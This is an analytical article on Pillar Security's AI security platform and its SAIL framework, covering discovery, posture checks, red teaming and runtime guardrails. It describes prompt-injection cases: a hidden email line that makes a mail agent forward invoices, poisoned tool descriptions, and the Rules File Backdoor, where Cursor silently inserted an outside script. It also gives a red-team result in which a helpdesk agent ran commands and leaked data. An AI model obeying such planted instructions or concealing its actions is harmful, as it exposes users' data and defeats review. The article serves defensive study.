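# Pillar Security's platform for securing AI applications across their lifecycle

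## The company and its account of the AI lifecycle

Pillar Security is a Tel Aviv company that sells software for securing other organisations' AI systems. Customers use a single platform to find their organisation's AI models and agents, check how staff have set them up, attack them in tests, filter their live traffic and enforce company policy on them. An agent here is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as querying a database or sending an email. Pillar also publishes a free framework, the Secure AI Lifecycle (SAIL), which sorts AI risks into seven phases from planning to retirement. Most public information about the platform comes from Pillar or its partners.

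### Founders, funding and the sale to Vanta

Dor Sarig and Ziv Karliner founded Pillar in October 2023. According to the company's About page, *Securing Software in the Intelligence Age*, Sarig worked in offensive security for Israel's Ministry of Defense and for the security firms Perimeter 81 and Cymulate. Karliner served in Israeli intelligence and then worked on financial cybercrime, cloud security and software supply chains at IBM Trusteer and Aqua Security.

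The company came out of stealth in April 2025 with $9 million in seed funding. Shield Capital led the round, joined by Golden Ventures, Ground Up Ventures and angel investors, CTech reported in *Pillar Security raises $9M in Seed funding to tackle AI-specific cyber threats*. Wrobel reported in *Israeli startup nabs funds to build defense layer* that Pillar had ten employees at the time and wanted thirty by the end of the year, and named Similarweb, Eleos Health and AvidXchange as customers. Refresh Miami later reported that Pillar had about 20 employees, still had just over $9 million in funding, and was preparing a Series A round. Pillar appears never to have announced that round. A different company, also named Pillar, announced a $20 million seed round in April 2026. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised on that deal, describes the company's product as a platform for hedging market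 risk and names Harsha Ramesh as its chief executive.

Pillar found a buyer instead of raising a Series A. In August 2025, CTech listed it among the Israeli startups attracting takeover interest after SentinelOne's $250 million deal for Prompt, another young AI security firm. Vanta, which sells software for governance, risk and compliance work, announced on 9 November 2026 that it was buying Pillar. Lazarus (2026), in *Vanta hits $300 million ARR as ‘shadow AI’ explodes across corporate America*, gave Vanta's valuation as $4.15 billion. Vanta is buying Pillar to connect customers' written AI policies to guardrails that enforce them on agents, according to Fairfield (2026) in *Vanta Wants ‘Black Belt Ninjas In Security And GRC’*. Fairfield wrote that Vanta had "acquired" the company, but the founders titled their announcement "Vanta to Acquire Pillar Security", so the deal may not have closed.

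Pillar Security's company page gives two conflicting sets of titles. One lists Sarig as chief executive and Karliner as chief technology officer, and the other lists Karliner as chief executive and Sarig as chief product officer. Press coverage of the 2025 funding round lists Sarig as chief executive, so Karliner probably holds the post now.

### Why ordinary application security misses some AI risks

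Conventional software keeps its code separate from the data it handles. If a customer types a command into the address field of an order form, a properly written program stores it as text and doesn't run it. A language model lacks this separation because it receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and any documents as text, all of which can affect what it does. Sarig described this to Refresh Miami as "data is now executable".

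Prompt injection is text that exploits the missing partition to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in a document, web page or tool result. People often confuse prompt injection with a jailbreak, which is an input meant to make a model ignore its safety training or its operator's rules. In its documentation for agents, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines prompt injection as instructions embedded in the content that agents process, which is the indirect form.

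Suppose a company connects an agent to an employee's mailbox and has it summarise new messages every morning. An outsider sends an email containing a line in tiny white type that tells the assistant to find last month's invoices and forward them to an outside address. The employee doesn't notice the line, but the model reads it along with the request for a summary. If the model complies, the agent forwards the invoices from the employee's own account. This requires no malware or stolen password, and the mail server processes the email as an attachment sent by an authorised user.

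Tools let a model that misreads its input take harmful actions, whereas a chatbot without them could have done little worse here than write a misleading summary. Companies are now adding tools quickly, often through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. The protocol gives attackers another way in, because the model also reads each tool's description, and an attacker who controls the description can hide instructions there.

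Pillar builds its sales argument on this. Two of its staff, Balzam and Yakir (2026), wrote in *Introducing SAIL 2.0 Framework* that the security products of the last twenty years assume that people decide and software executes, and that agents fail in a reasoning layer "where no firewall or EDR can see". (EDR, endpoint detection and response, is software that watches computers for malicious activity.) That is right about detection but too strong about prevention. A rule against sending attachments to unknown addresses, or a read-only mailbox connection, would have stopped the invoice leak whatever the model decided. Anthropic likewise recommends several layers of defence even though it designs its models to resist injection. SAIL itself relies heavily on two old security ideas, minimal permissions and isolation.

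Security teams also face shadow AI, which means AI systems that people in an organisation use or build without the security team's approval or knowledge. Lazarus wrote that most corporate employees in America have probably signed up for ChatGPT, and many for Claude or the coding tool Cursor, while their security teams either don't know or cannot keep up.

### The seven phases of SAIL

The founders published the first version of the framework in July 2025 in *Introducing the SAIL Framework* (Sarig and Karliner, 2025). Version 2.0 followed on 8 July 2026. It keeps the same seven phases but renames several and rewrites all of them around agents. The current text is Pillar Security's *Build your AI Security roadmap with the SAIL 2.0 framework* (2026).

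In the plan phase, a team settles its rules before anyone builds or buys an agent. It lists the intended uses, works out which laws and standards apply, and sets levels of protection according to risk. It also does threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker could abuse a system that may not have been built yet. Finally, it agrees on a procedure for vetting new models, tools, MCP servers and data sources. Sarig and Karliner give the example of a team that tries a generative model on customer data and overlooks the company's privacy requirements.

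In the code phase, which Pillar labels "Code/No Code", the team inventories every model, dataset, agent configuration, tool connection and MCP server, regardless of who created it. "No code" refers to tools for building software without programming. A business analyst can use one to release, without a security review, an agent that inherits the analyst's access rights.

During the build phase, the team carries out AI security posture management (AI-SPM), continuously checking AI assets for risky components, settings and permissions. It maps how the agents, identities, tools, memory and data sources in the inventory connect, then searches this graph for routes an attacker could take. It adds controls first where the protection requirements set in the plan phase are highest, and records the remaining exposure.

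The test phase consists of red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. Testers of agents try to divert an agent from its goal, plant false entries in its memory, secretly pass instructions from one agent to another, or gain extra privileges through a delegated task. In the first version, Sarig and Karliner also raised the concern that teams using different test methods and severity ratings can miss or underrate critical risks.

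In the deploy phase, before an agent goes live, the team sets up runtime guardrails, which check prompts, responses or tool calls while the system is in use and can log, mask or block them. Version 2.0 requires more than text filtering at this stage. The mailbox agent was allowed to read invoices and to send email, and the harm came from doing one after the other. Balzam and Yakir therefore want teams to "authorize every action, not just every session", grant tools one call at a time, and be able to pause or stop an agent midway.

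In the operate phase, agents run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks, interfaces and credentials they can reach. Sarig and Karliner give the example of an agent that writes Python code to automate a task. Without isolation or human oversight, that code could open a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider controls the machine. The current version extends isolation to messages between agents, so that an attacker who takes over one agent cannot use it to reach the next.

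In the last phase, monitor and retire, the team keeps records of each agent's reasoning, tool calls and data access, watches them for signs of drift or misuse, and passes what it learns back to the earlier phases. To retire an agent, the team revokes its account, changes its credentials, wipes or archives its memory, removes its scheduled triggers and files a final audit record.

### What version 2.0 changed

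The 2026 version of the framework adds retirement to the lifecycle, reflecting a shift in subject from largely models and the applications around them to software that acts. The 2025 version illustrated the monitoring phase with a model trained on customer reviews that slowly loses accuracy as language changes. The 2026 version instead describes an agent that no longer has an owner but still has live credentials and a scheduled trigger.

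The catalogue of risks grew from more than 70 entries to 91. Each entry now has a stable identifier, a concrete example, a list of affected assets, mitigations and references to outside standards. The additions include poisoned agent memory, poisoned tool descriptions, sandbox escape, and what Pillar calls maker-identity inheritance, where an agent acts with the access rights of the employee who built it. The new entries are more informative than the total because they cover attacks that barely apply to a model without memory or tools. The total depends on how finely the editors divide the risks.

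Version 2.0 also divides an organisation's AI assets into three zones by location. The code and pipeline zone holds models, datasets, prompts and agent configurations in source control and automated build systems, where one poisoned file can spread into every later build. Cloud agents run inside managed platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio or Salesforce Agentforce. Endpoint agents, such as coding assistants and AI browsers, run on employees' machines, where they can reach the user's credentials. Balzam and Yakir consider this zone the worst governed of the three. Autonomy tiers apply in all three zones and set how strict the controls on each agent should be and how deeply testers should probe it.

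Pillar's evidence for SAIL's popularity is a download count, which Balzam and Yakir give as more than 50,000 downloads in one place and as downloads by more than 50,000 security teams in another. The second claim would be a much larger achievement. The framework had outside reviewers, including security executives from JPMorganChase and Philip Morris International for the second version. But the reviewers of the first version included the security chiefs of Similarweb, Eleos Health and AvidXchange, the three companies that Wrobel had named as Pillar's customers a few months before. Their input reflects real practitioner experience but is weaker as independent endorsement.

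### From phases to products

An older Pillar Security product page, *The Pillar Platform*, divided the lifecycle into three parts rather than seven: development, application and usage. The company's August 2026 home page, *Securing the Agentic Workforce*, advertises five capabilities: discovery, posture management, red teaming, runtime guardrails and governance. These capabilities correspond to SAIL as follows.

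| SAIL phase | Advertised capability | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Governance | Partial: turns written policy into technical controls |
| Code/No Code | Discovery | Direct |
| Build | Posture management | Direct |
| Test | Red teaming | Direct |
| Deploy | Runtime guardrails | Direct |
| Operate | None | No sandbox on the list |
| Monitor and retire | Guardrails and governance | Monitoring and audit reports, but no retirement function |

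The platform's coverage of the three zones looks more complete. Sarig told Refresh Miami that the platform searches code repositories, cloud services and employees' machines. On those machines, Pillar Security's *Complete AI Security Across Your Entire Stack* promises an inventory of coding agents, MCP servers and plugins, and runtime monitoring of every prompt, tool call and command.

The gaps at the plan and operate stages are odd because Pillar had a product for each a year earlier. The Hacker News' *Pillar Security AI Security Platform*, a July 2025 walkthrough that the outlet labels a contributed piece from a partner, opens with an "AI workbench" where security teams and developers could try out an AI use case before writing code and generate likely attack scenarios for it. It also describes a sandbox where coding agents and MCP servers run apart from critical systems while the platform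 logs every action.

Neither product appears on the 2026 home page or in the AWS Marketplace listing, which is for the whole platform and has no separate add-ons. *Pillar Security Platform*, an undated entry in the third-party directory CybersecTools, is the only other mention, and it describes a sandbox environment as part of the guardrails. Pillar may have folded both functions into other parts of the platform, since threat modelling already fed its red teaming in 2025, or it may equally have dropped them. Judging by what Pillar advertises now, the platform covers four phases directly, two in part and the operate phase not at all, so a buyer who wants isolation for agents should ask for a demonstration or plan to get it elsewhere.

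### The feedback-loop claim

Pillar argues that customers should buy one platform instead of five separate tools because each part improves the next. The Hacker News called this a "closed feedback loop". For example, if a customer-service agent can issue refunds, discovery finds the agent and its refund tool, and posture management uses that information to map how an attacker might reach the tool. Red teaming then tries to trick the agent into issuing an unauthorised refund. If it succeeds, the agent's guardrails tighten against the same trick, and records of live traffic show which attacks to try next.

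Pillar Security has since changed the claim slightly. In 2025 it said the guardrails drew on threat modelling and red teaming, but it now describes "self-improving guardrails" that learn from red teaming and real-world interactions. The omission of threat modelling is consistent with the workbench's disappearance but does not prove it. The home page also quotes Tomer Maman, Similarweb's security chief, as saying that red-teaming findings continuously enrich his company's guardrails. Pillar Security chose this testimonial, and it includes no figures.

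Neither the walkthrough nor the home page includes a test of whether attack findings improve the guardrails. Such a test would not be hard to design. It could run a set of attacks, pass the findings to the guardrails, then run new variants of the attacks and count how many still succeed and how many legitimate requests the guardrails now block by mistake. The two sources also don't specify whether a finding changes a guardrail automatically or only after a person approves it. This matters to anyone running the system because an automatic change could start blocking ordinary work.

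Even the size of the data behind the loop is unclear. Wrobel's report on the April 2025 launch mentioned threat intelligence from over 50 million AI application interactions. Three months later, The Hacker News put the figure at over 10 million. The two figures may be counts of different things, but Pillar's public material doesn't define "interaction" in a way that would reconcile them.

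## Finding AI assets, assessing their risk and enforcing policy

Pillar's posture checks, attack tests and policies all start from an inventory of the customer's AI systems, so they don't cover any agent missing from it.

### What discovery connects to and records

Pillar builds the inventory by connecting to the places where an organisation keeps or runs AI. The Hacker News lists code repositories, data platforms, AI frameworks, identity providers (the services that manage employees' logins) and local environments. Pillar searches these for models, prompts, datasets, agents, tools, MCP servers and coding agents. According to Pillar Security's *AI Discovery & Posture*, the platform then links each asset to an owner, a department and the sensitivity of the data involved. This lets a security team distinguish a bot that answers questions about the canteen menu from one that reads medical records.

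The most detailed public account of the inventory comes from another company. JupiterOne sells software that maps an organisation's computers, accounts and code, and in July 2026 it released an integration that imports Pillar's records. JupiterOne's documentation lists the fields it reads:

| Record | Examples of its contents |
|---|---|
| Developer's machine | Username, dates of first and latest scans, number of findings at each severity |
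| Coding agent on the machine | Name, version, number of MCP servers, permission mode, whether a sandbox is on |
| Code repository | AI frameworks, model providers, coding assistants, MCP clients |
| Tool | File and line where a developer defined it, category such as read-only or code execution, whether Pillar flagged it as poisoned |
| Issue | Kind of evidence, location, open or closed |

The permission mode (ask, auto or bypass) shows how much a coding agent can do without a person's approval. A security team could combine it with the sandbox field to list every agent that runs commands without approval on an unprotected machine. Few companies could compile that list by asking their developers.

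The business context is harder to confirm. JupiterOne imports a user and an organisation for each coding agent, but its list has no field for department or data sensitivity, though it may have chosen not to import them. Pillar's public material doesn't explain where the context comes from. Staff could type it in, or the software could look it up in the identity provider or infer it from code. The source matters because Pillar uses the same context to rank risks and apply policy.

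### What "agentless" means on an employee's laptop

Pillar describes its discovery integrations as agentless. "Agent" here has its older security meaning of a small program that stays on a computer and reports to a central server, not an AI agent. Working without one is straightforward for a code repository, since the customer authorises Pillar to read the repository over the internet and installs nothing.

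Some Pillar code almost certainly runs on employees' laptops, although Pillar Security includes endpoints among the systems it reaches "without agents". On another page, the company tells customers to deploy its endpoint product through mobile device management (MDM), software that IT departments use to install programs and settings on employees' machines remotely. JupiterOne also records how many scan reports each machine has submitted and the username under which the latest scan ran.

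The two descriptions are compatible if that code doesn't stay on the device. NeuralTrust, another AI security vendor, uses MDM to send out a script that lists the AI software on a device, reports back and exits. A Pillar scan that worked the same way would be agentless in the sense that no program keeps running afterwards. But Pillar also says its endpoint product monitors every prompt, tool call and command, which requires either a resident program or a hook inside the coding agent. A buyer whose IT department limits resident software should ask Pillar what stays on the machine for inventory and what stays for monitoring.

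Karliner (2026), in *Introducing: Pillar For AI Coding Agents*, lists Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, Antigravity, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the coding agents that the endpoint product covers. These agents store their settings in various hidden folders in each user's home directory, so a central IT team has no obvious place to look. Pillar also checks dependency files, which list the outside software a project uses, for signs of AI tools that employees installed without approval.

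### What an inventory misses

Pillar can inventory only what its connections reach, so it cannot list an agent in a repository that nobody connected, or on a contractor's laptop outside the company's MDM. Karliner's claim that Pillar scans "every workstation" can be true only of workstations the customer has enrolled. This limit matters because Pillar promises to find shadow AI, and employees who avoid the approval process may also use machines and accounts that the company doesn't manage.

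The platform can record that a customer uses an AI feature in another company's online software, but Pillar Security calls these features black boxes whose model and internals the customer cannot inspect. It offers to test them from outside.

Pillar advertises continuous scanning that detects new systems as teams deploy them, but does not say how often it scans. Each repository record shows the date and status of its latest scan, so a customer can see which parts of the inventory have not been scanned recently.

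### Checking dependencies, permissions and settings

Once an asset is in the inventory, posture management examines what it depends on and what it can do. Dependency tracing traces a model to its publisher and lists the datasets, frameworks and packages associated with it. The file format also matters because some formats can run code as soon as a program loads the model. In one scenario from Pillar Security's *One Platform to Secure your AI Stack*, the platform blocks a model that uses an unsafe format and comes from an unverified publisher.

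Pillar Security checks whether agents have access they don't need. A wildcard permission, for example, allows every action on a cloud storage service when the agent may only need to read one folder. Pillar Security also flags agents that can change production systems without a person's confirmation, and agents that run with the broad access of the employee who made them. It promises to track what has changed since the last known good state, including new tool connections, which would catch an agent that gained a payment tool after passing review.

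For coding agents, the checks concentrate on settings. Karliner lists automatic command execution, optional authentication, untrusted MCP servers, and direct connections to a model that bypass the company's AI gateway, the proxy that routes its AI traffic. Pillar also searches MCP configurations for stored passwords. Most of these are familiar mistakes that a competent engineer could find one at a time, so the product's value would lie in checking thousands of machines repeatedly.

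The issue categories that JupiterOne imports fit this description. They cover secrets, personal data, payment-card data, access capabilities, prompt injection and evasion. The affected assets are tools or metaprompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The Hacker News described Pillar's analysis as static and dynamic. Static analysis examines code and settings without running them, and all the checks above could work that way. Dynamic analysis observes a system as it runs, but the article gave no example of what Pillar learns from it.

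### From separate findings to a ranked list

Checking components one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. For example, an agent might read customer reviews and have access to a search tool that can query the production database. Each connection may be justified on its own, but together they could let a stranger reach the database by writing a review. SAIL's build phase calls for a graph meant to expose such combinations, and Pillar's platform draws one for each customer.

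Such a route is still a hypothesis, because the permissions would allow an attack but the model might ignore the injected instruction. Pillar uses Red Graph, its attack-testing product, to test this. The relationships in the data JupiterOne imports from Pillar are also much simpler than those Pillar describes in its own graph. They link users to agents and repositories to tools, but not tools to the data they can reach, so a customer could not reconstruct the attack routes from them.

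Pillar Security ranks findings by severity (how much damage a flaw could do), exploitability (how easily an attacker could use it) and business context. Two flaws that look identical can differ in urgency because of their business context. For example, an exposed password to a test database is less urgent than one to the payroll system. The company's home page also mentions blast radius, which is how much an attacker could reach after taking over a single component.

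Pillar has published no formula for combining these factors. Its *Critical AI Security Questions We Help You Solve* advertises "real-time posture scoring", and another Pillar page offers "continuous risk scoring" across all AI assets. The AWS Marketplace listing repeats the claim. None of these sources gives the weights, the scale or a worked example. JupiterOne's documentation lists four severity levels, from low to critical, for findings on a machine, but doesn't explain how Pillar assigns them.

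There are no public figures for the share of AI assets that Pillar's discovery finds, the share of real weaknesses that its posture checks catch, or the share of its findings that are false alarms. The AWS listing had no customer reviews in November 2026. During a trial, a customer could roughly estimate the detection rates by adding a few dozen known agents and misconfigurations to its own systems and counting how many Pillar reports.

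### Why configuration files count as assets

Pillar's own research gives a good reason to include rule files, which an ordinary software inventory might skip. Coding assistants read these files to learn a team's coding standards and project structure. Developers share them within companies and download them from public collections, usually treating them as harmless settings.

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an attack that Pillar named the Rules File Backdoor. Pillar's researchers hid instructions in a rule file as text that the model could read but a human reviewer could not see. When they asked for a simple web page, Cursor added a script from an outside site and didn't mention it in its reply. They also demonstrated the attack on GitHub Copilot. A poisoned file affects everyone who works on the project, and it often survives when another team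 copies the repository.

Neither vendor accepted the finding as a flaw in its product. Cursor told Pillar that the risk was the user's responsibility and maintained that position after receiving more detail. GitHub said that users are responsible for reviewing the suggestions they accept from Copilot. But on 1 May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden text. Karliner presents this as a result of Pillar's research, which the timing supports but does not prove.

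The vendors' argument has some merit, because the attack works only if someone brings a malicious file into the project, and a person who can do that may be able to add malicious code directly. But a reviewer who might notice malicious code would almost certainly miss invisible text. GitHub's warning addresses this problem. The OECD's AI incident monitor also covers the finding in *Invisible 'Rules File Backdoor' Threatens AI Code Assistants* (2025), but the entry's summary is AI-generated and adds no independent test.

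Karliner recommends reviewing AI configuration files as strictly as executable code. Pillar's inventory helps find these files by recording whether a repository contains rule files for each coding assistant. It is less clear how the platform reports a bad one. The "poisoned" flag in JupiterOne's import applies to tools rather than rule files, though Pillar may report a bad rule file as a prompt-injection issue. The company also offers a free rule-file scanner outside the main platform.

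### Turning a written policy into a rule

Software can enforce only the parts of a company's AI policy that it can check. It can check whether a model is on an approved list, for example, but not whether employees follow a general instruction such as "use AI responsibly". Pillar Security's *Governance & Compliance* describes controls for rules that software can check. Administrators can define the permitted models and frameworks, restrict AI data to approved regions, and control who may deploy models or change the policies. Pillar also tracks model licences and flags conflicts before a model enters production.

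Pillar has to inventory AI assets before it can enforce policy on them. For example, to enforce a rule that customer data must stay in the European Union, Pillar would need a record of which agents handle customer data and where their models run. If an agent's sensitivity label is wrong, Pillar will either fail to apply the rule to that agent or block something harmless. People still have to choose the approved models and define what counts as customer data, so Pillar's promise to translate policy into controls covers only part of the work.

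The response to a violation varies across Pillar's own scenarios. When an agent connects to an unapproved MCP server, the platform raises an alert. Pillar Security says it "blocks inference" when an unapproved model reaches production, which means the model stops answering requests until someone approves it. Other findings go to the customer's ticketing system to be fixed. Karliner writes that for coding agents, customers can choose to log an event, send an alert, block an operation or end the session.

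Pillar can find an unapproved model with read access to a repository, but to block the model it must also control a step the model has to pass through, such as the release pipeline, the AI gateway or the employee's machine. Customers who connect Pillar only for visibility should therefore expect alerts rather than blocking. A diagram from Pillar Security shows modules called Pillar Scan and Pillar Gate inspecting models, tools and prompts on the way from repository to production. Pillar Gate's name suggests that it can hold back a release.

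Pillar also checks outside suppliers' AI services against the customer's policies before the services can access internal data. As with the black-box features above, it can judge these services only by what suppliers disclose and how the services behave.

### Audit reports and the EU AI Act

Pillar also uses these records for compliance reports. The platform logs model deployments, policy decisions and compliance checks, then combines these logs with findings from discovery, attack tests and guardrails. It sorts the evidence by the requirements of a chosen standard and points out gaps. Pillar offers reports for the EU AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), SOC 2 (an audit of a service company's controls) and ISO 42001 (a standard for managing AI within an organisation).

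Pillar advertises this as "zero manual effort", which is plausible for collecting logs but too strong for compliance as a whole. A log can prove that a manager approved a model on a certain day, but not that the manager understood the risks or that the employee responsible for overseeing an agent has time to do so.

SAIL takes a more careful approach, citing for each risk the closest matching controls from up to five outside frameworks. Users can filter the catalogue by the framework that applies to them and get a checklist in that framework's terms. Version 2.0 added the EU AI Act, a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications from the security foundation OWASP, and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. In the announcement, Balzam and Yakir caution that the mappings "indicate alignment, not automatic compliance", which should also apply to the platform's reports.

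A compliance plan that still has the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems starting on 2 August 2026 is outdated. The European Union's amending regulation moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, confirms the Annex III date. Systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

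The transparency rules in Article 50 still took effect on the original date, 2 August 2026, according to COBALT, another law firm. Providers whose systems were already generating synthetic text, images, audio or video before then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output. An ordinary customer-support agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but its provider must make sure that customers know they are dealing with AI. SAIL 2.0 came out on 8 July 2026, the day the European Parliament and the Council signed the amendment, so anyone using its AI Act checklist should compare it with the current text of the Act.

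### An illustrative example: the support agent

In a hypothetical example, an online shop builds an agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders in a database and issues refunds through a tool. To save time, the developer connects the agent to the database with an administrator's account, which can read and change every customer's record.

Pillar scans the shop's repository and finds the agent framework, the model provider and the two tools, with the file and line where the developer defined each. The inventory entry lists the support engineering team as owner and marks the data as sensitive. The code shows which account the agent uses, but Pillar needs a connection to the data platform or identity provider to learn what that account can do. Without that connection, the entry would look complete but omit the worst problem.

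With the connection in place, the posture check finds that the account has far more access than an order lookup requires and that the refund tool works without human approval. The graph links both findings to the customer's message box. Anyone can write to customer support, so the findings rank high for exploitability, and the money and personal data at stake raise their ranking further. The same account would probably rank lower if it were behind a tool that only two administrators could open.

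The shop's written policy gives support agents read-only access to customer data and requires a person to approve refunds above €50. An administrator has entered both as rules. If the agent is awaiting release, the pipeline stops it and the owner receives a ticket. If it is already live, blocking it would shut down customer support, so the shop might prefer an alert and a two-day deadline.

The developer gives the agent a new account that can read only the current customer's orders, and adds the approval step. The next scan closes both issues, and the log keeps the findings and the policy decision for an auditor. A customer might still persuade the agent to pay an undeserved refund of €40. Permission checks cannot measure how often that would work, so the shop would have to run test attacks on the agent to find out.

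## Attack testing and runtime guardrails

The shop could run those attacks with Red Graph, which Pillar launched in December 2025 and expanded into the Red Graph Suite on 6 August 2026. According to Pillar, Red Graph's findings also tune the guardrails that check an agent's live traffic.

### How Red Graph tests an agent

Red Graph reaches an agent through the agent's own interface. According to *Pillar Security Unveils RedGraph* (Sarig and Karliner, 2025), the customer supplies a web address or a user login and changes no code. Red Graph then probes the agent for its standing instructions, tools, knowledge sources and permissions, and graphs the results. Pillar's posture checks produce a similar graph from code and settings. The two graphs can differ because probing may miss some of the live agent's tools, and the code may define tools that the live agent cannot use.

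Red Graph's AI agents attack the target by holding long conversations with it and changing tactics when it refuses. Each attack has an objective, such as getting a refund from the shop on an order that doesn't qualify. A simpler testing tool that sends the model a fixed list of prompts and grades the replies would miss failures that involve the target's tools, such as several harmless actions that add up to a harmful one.

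According to Sarig (2026) in *Pillar launches Red Graph Suite*, Red Graph supplies a video, a log of the agent's actions and the full conversation for each finding. The log matters most, because the conversation can include confirmation of a refund even if the agent never called the refund tool. In *Red Teaming & Attack Surface Exposure*, Pillar Security also promises steps for reproducing each attack, which would let developers check a fix themselves.

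Red Graph reruns the same objectives on each new release of the agent. It calculates a success rate for each objective and labels it stable, newly found, hardened or regressed. An agent's behaviour can change when someone edits its instructions or the model provider updates the model, even if the customer's developers have not changed the code.

Test attacks through a real interface can cause damage. If one gets the shop's live agent to issue a refund, the shop loses money. Neither launch post explains how Red Graph limits such damage, so a customer would be wise to first test a copy of the agent that uses dummy data. A customer also needs an outside supplier's permission before having Pillar test that supplier's AI service.

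### The helpdesk test

In its launch example, Pillar tested an AI agent that handles IT helpdesk tickets. The attacks achieved 15 of 17 objectives, or 88%. Sarig wrote that within minutes the agent had run commands on its host machine, leaked internal data and made database queries it should not have made. Pillar then reran the 17 objectives on later releases and recorded which defences held, which broke and which got worse after a fix.

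Sarig doesn't name the agent, its owner or its model, or say who chose the objectives. He also gives no scores for the later releases, although tracking releases is the suite's main selling point. The number of releases is unclear too, because the main text of the post counts "six versions in all", while its FAQ describes six after the first.

The number of attempts per objective is also missing. An attack that works on 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, so the 88% could describe an agent that fails on nearly every attempt or one that fails only occasionally but was attacked many times. Comparisons between releases have the same problem, because an attack that succeeds by luck in one round and fails in the next looks like an improvement.

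The launch post also cites the EU AI Act as a reason to test now, but the EU had already postponed the start date the post gives for the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems.

### Where the guardrails check a request

Customers can connect Pillar's runtime guardrails to an AI gateway, so that every request passing through the gateway also goes to Pillar for a verdict. The fullest public descriptions of this come from two gateways, TrueFoundry and LiteLLM. TrueFoundry (2026) lists four checkpoints, shown here with examples from the shop:

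| Checkpoint | What Pillar scans | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model input | The prompt | A customer tells the agent to ignore the refund rules |
| Model output | The reply, before the user sees it | The reply contains another customer's address |
| Before a tool call | The tool's name and arguments | The agent requests every customer's orders |
| After a tool result | The data the tool returned | An order note contains hidden instructions |

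However, TrueFoundry tells customers in its current setup guide to configure only the model input and output checks. Pillar might still catch a poisoned tool result one step later, because the gateway by default sends Pillar the whole conversation with each model request. But a customer who follows the guide exactly has no dedicated check between the agent's decision to call a tool and the call itself.

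LiteLLM's documentation describes three modes that differ in timing. Pre-call mode scans the user's input before the model receives it. Parallel mode ("during_call") scans the same input while the model processes it. Post-call mode scans the full conversation after the model replies. LiteLLM recommends combining pre-call and post-call, and lists no mode for tool calls.

### What the scanners look for and return

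The TrueFoundry integration offers seven scanners:

- jailbreaks
- prompt injection, both direct and indirect
- personal and payment-card data, in more than forty categories
- secrets, such as passwords and access keys
- toxic language
- other unsafe content or content that breaks the customer's policy
- invisible characters, as in the Rules File Backdoor

Pillar's response contains a session identifier, a true-or-false flag, the scanners that fired, and evidence (the offending text and its position). Customers can switch off the scanner and evidence fields.

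In LiteLLM's example, a user asks for Python code to access a GitHub repository and pastes in an access token, a string that works like a password. The secret scanner detects the token, and the application receives an error instead of an answer. The error labels the string as a GitHub token, gives its position as characters 66 to 106 of the prompt, and includes the whole token in the evidence field.

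The scanners' categories overlap. In LiteLLM's example of a prompt injection, the user asks the model to ignore its guidelines, and Pillar reports a jailbreak. An earlier version of TrueFoundry's setup guide, *Pillar Security Integration*, shows Pillar reporting a nearly identical prompt as prompt injection. Pillar blocks the request in both examples, so the label makes little difference to protection, but separate counts of the two attacks aren't very reliable.

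### Blocking, delay and failure

Customers have to decide whether to block flagged requests or only log them. In an older version of LiteLLM's documentation, Pillar's flag was only a recommendation, and a LiteLLM setting determined whether to block the request or log it, with logging as the default. The current version has no such setting, and its "Monitor Mode" example, meant for logging without blocking, uses the same settings as the recommended configuration. The choice may have moved to Pillar's own policies, since TrueFoundry's guide mentions a policy that customers can set to "Monitor". Sending a few test prompts would show whether a customer's setup blocks anything.

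Checks can also slow the agent down. TrueFoundry runs a pass-or-block check on the input in parallel with the model and cancels the model call if Pillar flags the prompt, so a legitimate request waits no longer for its first word. *Pillar + TrueFoundry* (Sarig, 2026) instead describes sending the prompt to the model only after Pillar has allowed it. With a parallel check, the model provider may already have a secret such as the GitHub token by the time Pillar flags it.

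Output checks need the complete reply, so the user waits for the model to finish and then for the scan. TrueFoundry's gateway skips these checks when an application streams its replies, showing each word as the model produces it, so customers have to choose between streaming and the gateway's output checks.

TrueFoundry advertises about 3 milliseconds of added latency, but that covers only the gateway's own overhead. Neither company gives a figure for Pillar's scanning time. Scanning can take much longer than the gateway's overhead. In *Securing AI agents*, Matsuzaki reported that a guardrail from the monitoring company Datadog took about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds per check, and more than ten seconds for the six checks in one turn. Pillar may be much faster, and TrueFoundry's customers can check the gateway's traces, which record how long each scan took.

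If Pillar doesn't answer within five seconds, TrueFoundry's gateway treats the check as an error. Under the "Enforce" setting it then blocks the request, so an outage at Pillar would also stop the customer's agent. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" lets the request through unchecked, and "Audit" logs but never blocks. TrueFoundry advises customers to start with Audit, then move to the setting that ignores errors, and to use Enforce where they need strict compliance. The shop could mix these settings so that during an outage the agent still answers delivery questions but doesn't issue refunds.

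### Masked data and stored secrets

Pillar can mask sensitive data with a placeholder instead of blocking the whole prompt. On TrueFoundry, masking works only if the customer lets Pillar modify content and sets Pillar's policy on private information to Monitor. The gateway masks the data before calling the model, which keeps it from the model provider but adds the full scanning time to the response time.

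The data still reaches Pillar, which keeps the unmasked original in its audit logs, according to LiteLLM's documentation. Pillar Security's *Runtime Guardrails* advertises logs of every prompt, response and tool call with "long-term retention", but gives no retention period. Customers can turn off storage of session data for Pillar's dashboard, but the integration guides don't specify whether this also removes the originals from the audit logs.

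The evidence field can create more copies of a secret. In the GitHub example, the application receives the token in an error message, which it may write to its own logs. TrueFoundry also records Pillar's evidence in its request traces, which customers can export to other monitoring tools. LiteLLM recommends always leaving evidence on for troubleshooting, but a customer whose prompts often contain secrets might prefer to turn it off after testing, since users can usually tell from the scanner's name why a request failed.

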